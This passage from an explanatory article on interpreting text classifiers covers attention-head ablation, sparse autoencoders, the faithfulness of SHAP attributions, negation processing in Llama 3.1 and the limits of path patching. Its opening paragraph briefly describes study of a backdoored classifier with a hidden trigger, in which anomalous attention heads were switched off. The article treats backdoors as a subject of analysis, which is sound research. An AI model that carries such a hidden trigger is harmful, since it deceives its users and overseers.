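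*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) also switched off heads, this time in classifiers with a hidden trigger, choosing those whose attention behaved abnormally on texts with the trigger. Removing one type of these heads raised accuracy on IMDB reviews containing the trigger by 22.29%, though the purpose was to study the heads' role, not to repair the model. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues instead reduced the actor-name shortcut by training the model to favour relationships that hold across different groups of data. They report that this method needs careful tuning for cues with a meaning of their own, such as actors' names.

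### Sparse autoencoders and missing signals

Attention heads and individual neurons usually take part in many unrelated computations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations at one layer as a combination of a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that shows which texts activate a feature and how often the classifier mislabels them. One feature of the paper's news classifier responds to sports statistics. The tool can suggest a cue that nobody had thought of, but like a count of words and labels, it shows only a correlation.

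*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether attribution scores identify the features that matter. The study used GPT-2 with a 32,768-feature autoencoder on sentences from SST-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained simple classifiers to predict sentiment from the autoencoder's features at the last token, and applied SHAP to those classifiers.

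They then made 100 pairs of sentences for each of two edits. One edit deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, and the other added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to the end of a neutral sentence. A good method should give higher scores to the features whose activation the edit changed than to randomly chosen ones. SHAP achieved an AUROC of 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance. Yet GPT-2 did respond to the deletions, as its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction in 77% of those pairs.

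Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so that none stands out. The experiment's design may also have contributed, because the insertions were always at the end of the sentence, close to the token where the researchers read the features, while the deleted words could be anywhere. A fairer comparison would insert and delete the same words at the same positions.

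Given this result, finding no negation feature among the highest-scoring ones for the example review is weak evidence that the model ignores "and could not", because the method may fail to detect a signal that is missing or spread over many features. The experiment deleted sentiment words, not negations, so it does not show how often this happens with "not". A developer can learn more by changing the ending to "and did" and directly comparing the activations and output of the two versions.

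The study also found that, for the more complex of the two sentiment classifiers, the attribution methods SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input ranked features similarly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 between methods. Their correlations with the measured effects of changing the features were at most 0.28. This supports the earlier argument that agreement between methods does not prove them correct. But the comparison is a harsher test than it looks, because the scores explained the added classifier, while the researchers measured the effects on GPT-2's choice of next word. A score could be faithful to the classifier and still predict those effects poorly.

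Other researchers remove features to test the autoencoder itself. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a test with a classifier that predicts people's professions from biased data. The test finds the features most useful for predicting the unwanted signal, sets them to zero and measures accuracy on balanced data. *Aligned Training* (2026) applies this test to models with up to about 2 billion parameters and treats a higher score as a sign that the unwanted signal is confined to features one can remove without harming the rest. Like TCAV, the test requires labelled examples of a cue someone already suspects.

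### A negation that the model registers and then overrides

Internal evidence can distinguish two faults that produce the same output. In the edited versions of the example review, changing "and could not" to "and did" raised the score for "negative" by only 0.27. The ending may have had little effect anywhere in the network, or some components may have responded to it strongly while others cancelled most of the response.

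The second possibility occurs in Zhou and colleagues' 2026 experiments on negation, in which six language models reacted to "not" but often gave the wrong answer. In Llama 3.1, attention around layer 14 helped the model process the negation by contributing a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" made words such as "solid" more likely. Attention around layer 17 worked against this by favouring the answer that would have been right without "not".

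The researchers then restricted the later heads at the last position to copying information only from the first and last tokens. Accuracy on prompts with "not" rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama 3.1, and to between 64% and 69% for all six models. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because they come from whichever starting layer for the restriction gave the best result. The task was sentence completion, and a sentiment classifier may process "and could not" differently.

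For the example review, a heatmap that leaves the ending pale would fit the small change in output whether the model never processes the ending or processes it and then overrides it. The repair depends on which is happening. A model that never processes such endings needs to learn them, perhaps from more examples, while one that overrides them might improve if the developer weakens a few late components.

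### When internal evidence settles a dispute

If a heatmap highlights "hate" but replacing that word with any of several others barely changes the score, the heatmap is still wrong even if a head attends strongly to "hate", because the output hardly depends on the word. A network can also contain information without using it. Khan and colleagues could identify an option's name from its marker at the first layer, but blocking attention to the names in the early layers had almost no effect on the shortcut. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes models trained on sequences of brackets. A certain attention pattern predicted that a model would follow a particular rule on unfamiliar inputs, yet switching off the heads with that pattern made models follow the rule more often.

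Tracing is more useful when the result of an edit has several explanations. The drop after "expected" replaced "wanted" could come from losing a negative construction or from gaining a positive one. Suppose path patching shows that one head accounts for most of the drop. The developer can then compare its contribution to the "negative" score in each version with its average over ordinary reviews (all numbers invented):

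| Explanation | With "wanted" | With "expected" | Ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| A negative construction disappears | +2.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| A positive construction appears | +0.1 | −2.3 | +0.1 |

Path patching alone would give a difference of 2.4 in both rows, because it measures only the contrast between two texts. A poorly chosen replacement word makes the trace faulty too. Trying more replacement words could also distinguish between the explanations, without access to the weights.

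Intervening inside the network raises a problem similar to that of deleting words. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention and switching off heads create activations that the model never encountered in training. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that two methods of removal, setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with ones from other inputs, led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. A successful trace may also not be the only possible one. In small networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that each reproduced the model's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit.

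A developer can reduce these doubts by writing down a prediction and testing it on new reviews. Of the 12 scorable predictions that Khan and colleagues wrote down, 9 failed, including the one about which layers read the names. If a few heads carry the effect of "I wanted to", switching them off should lower the "negative" score on new reviews containing the phrase and leave other reviews almost unchanged. Switching off the same number of random heads should not have this effect.

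Such a result would strongly support the evidence from edits that point to the phrase, because the two tests have different side effects. Replacing "wanted" changes the review's meaning and style, while switching off heads changes the network but not the text. If both lower the score on the same reviews, an awkward replacement word is unlikely to be the cause.
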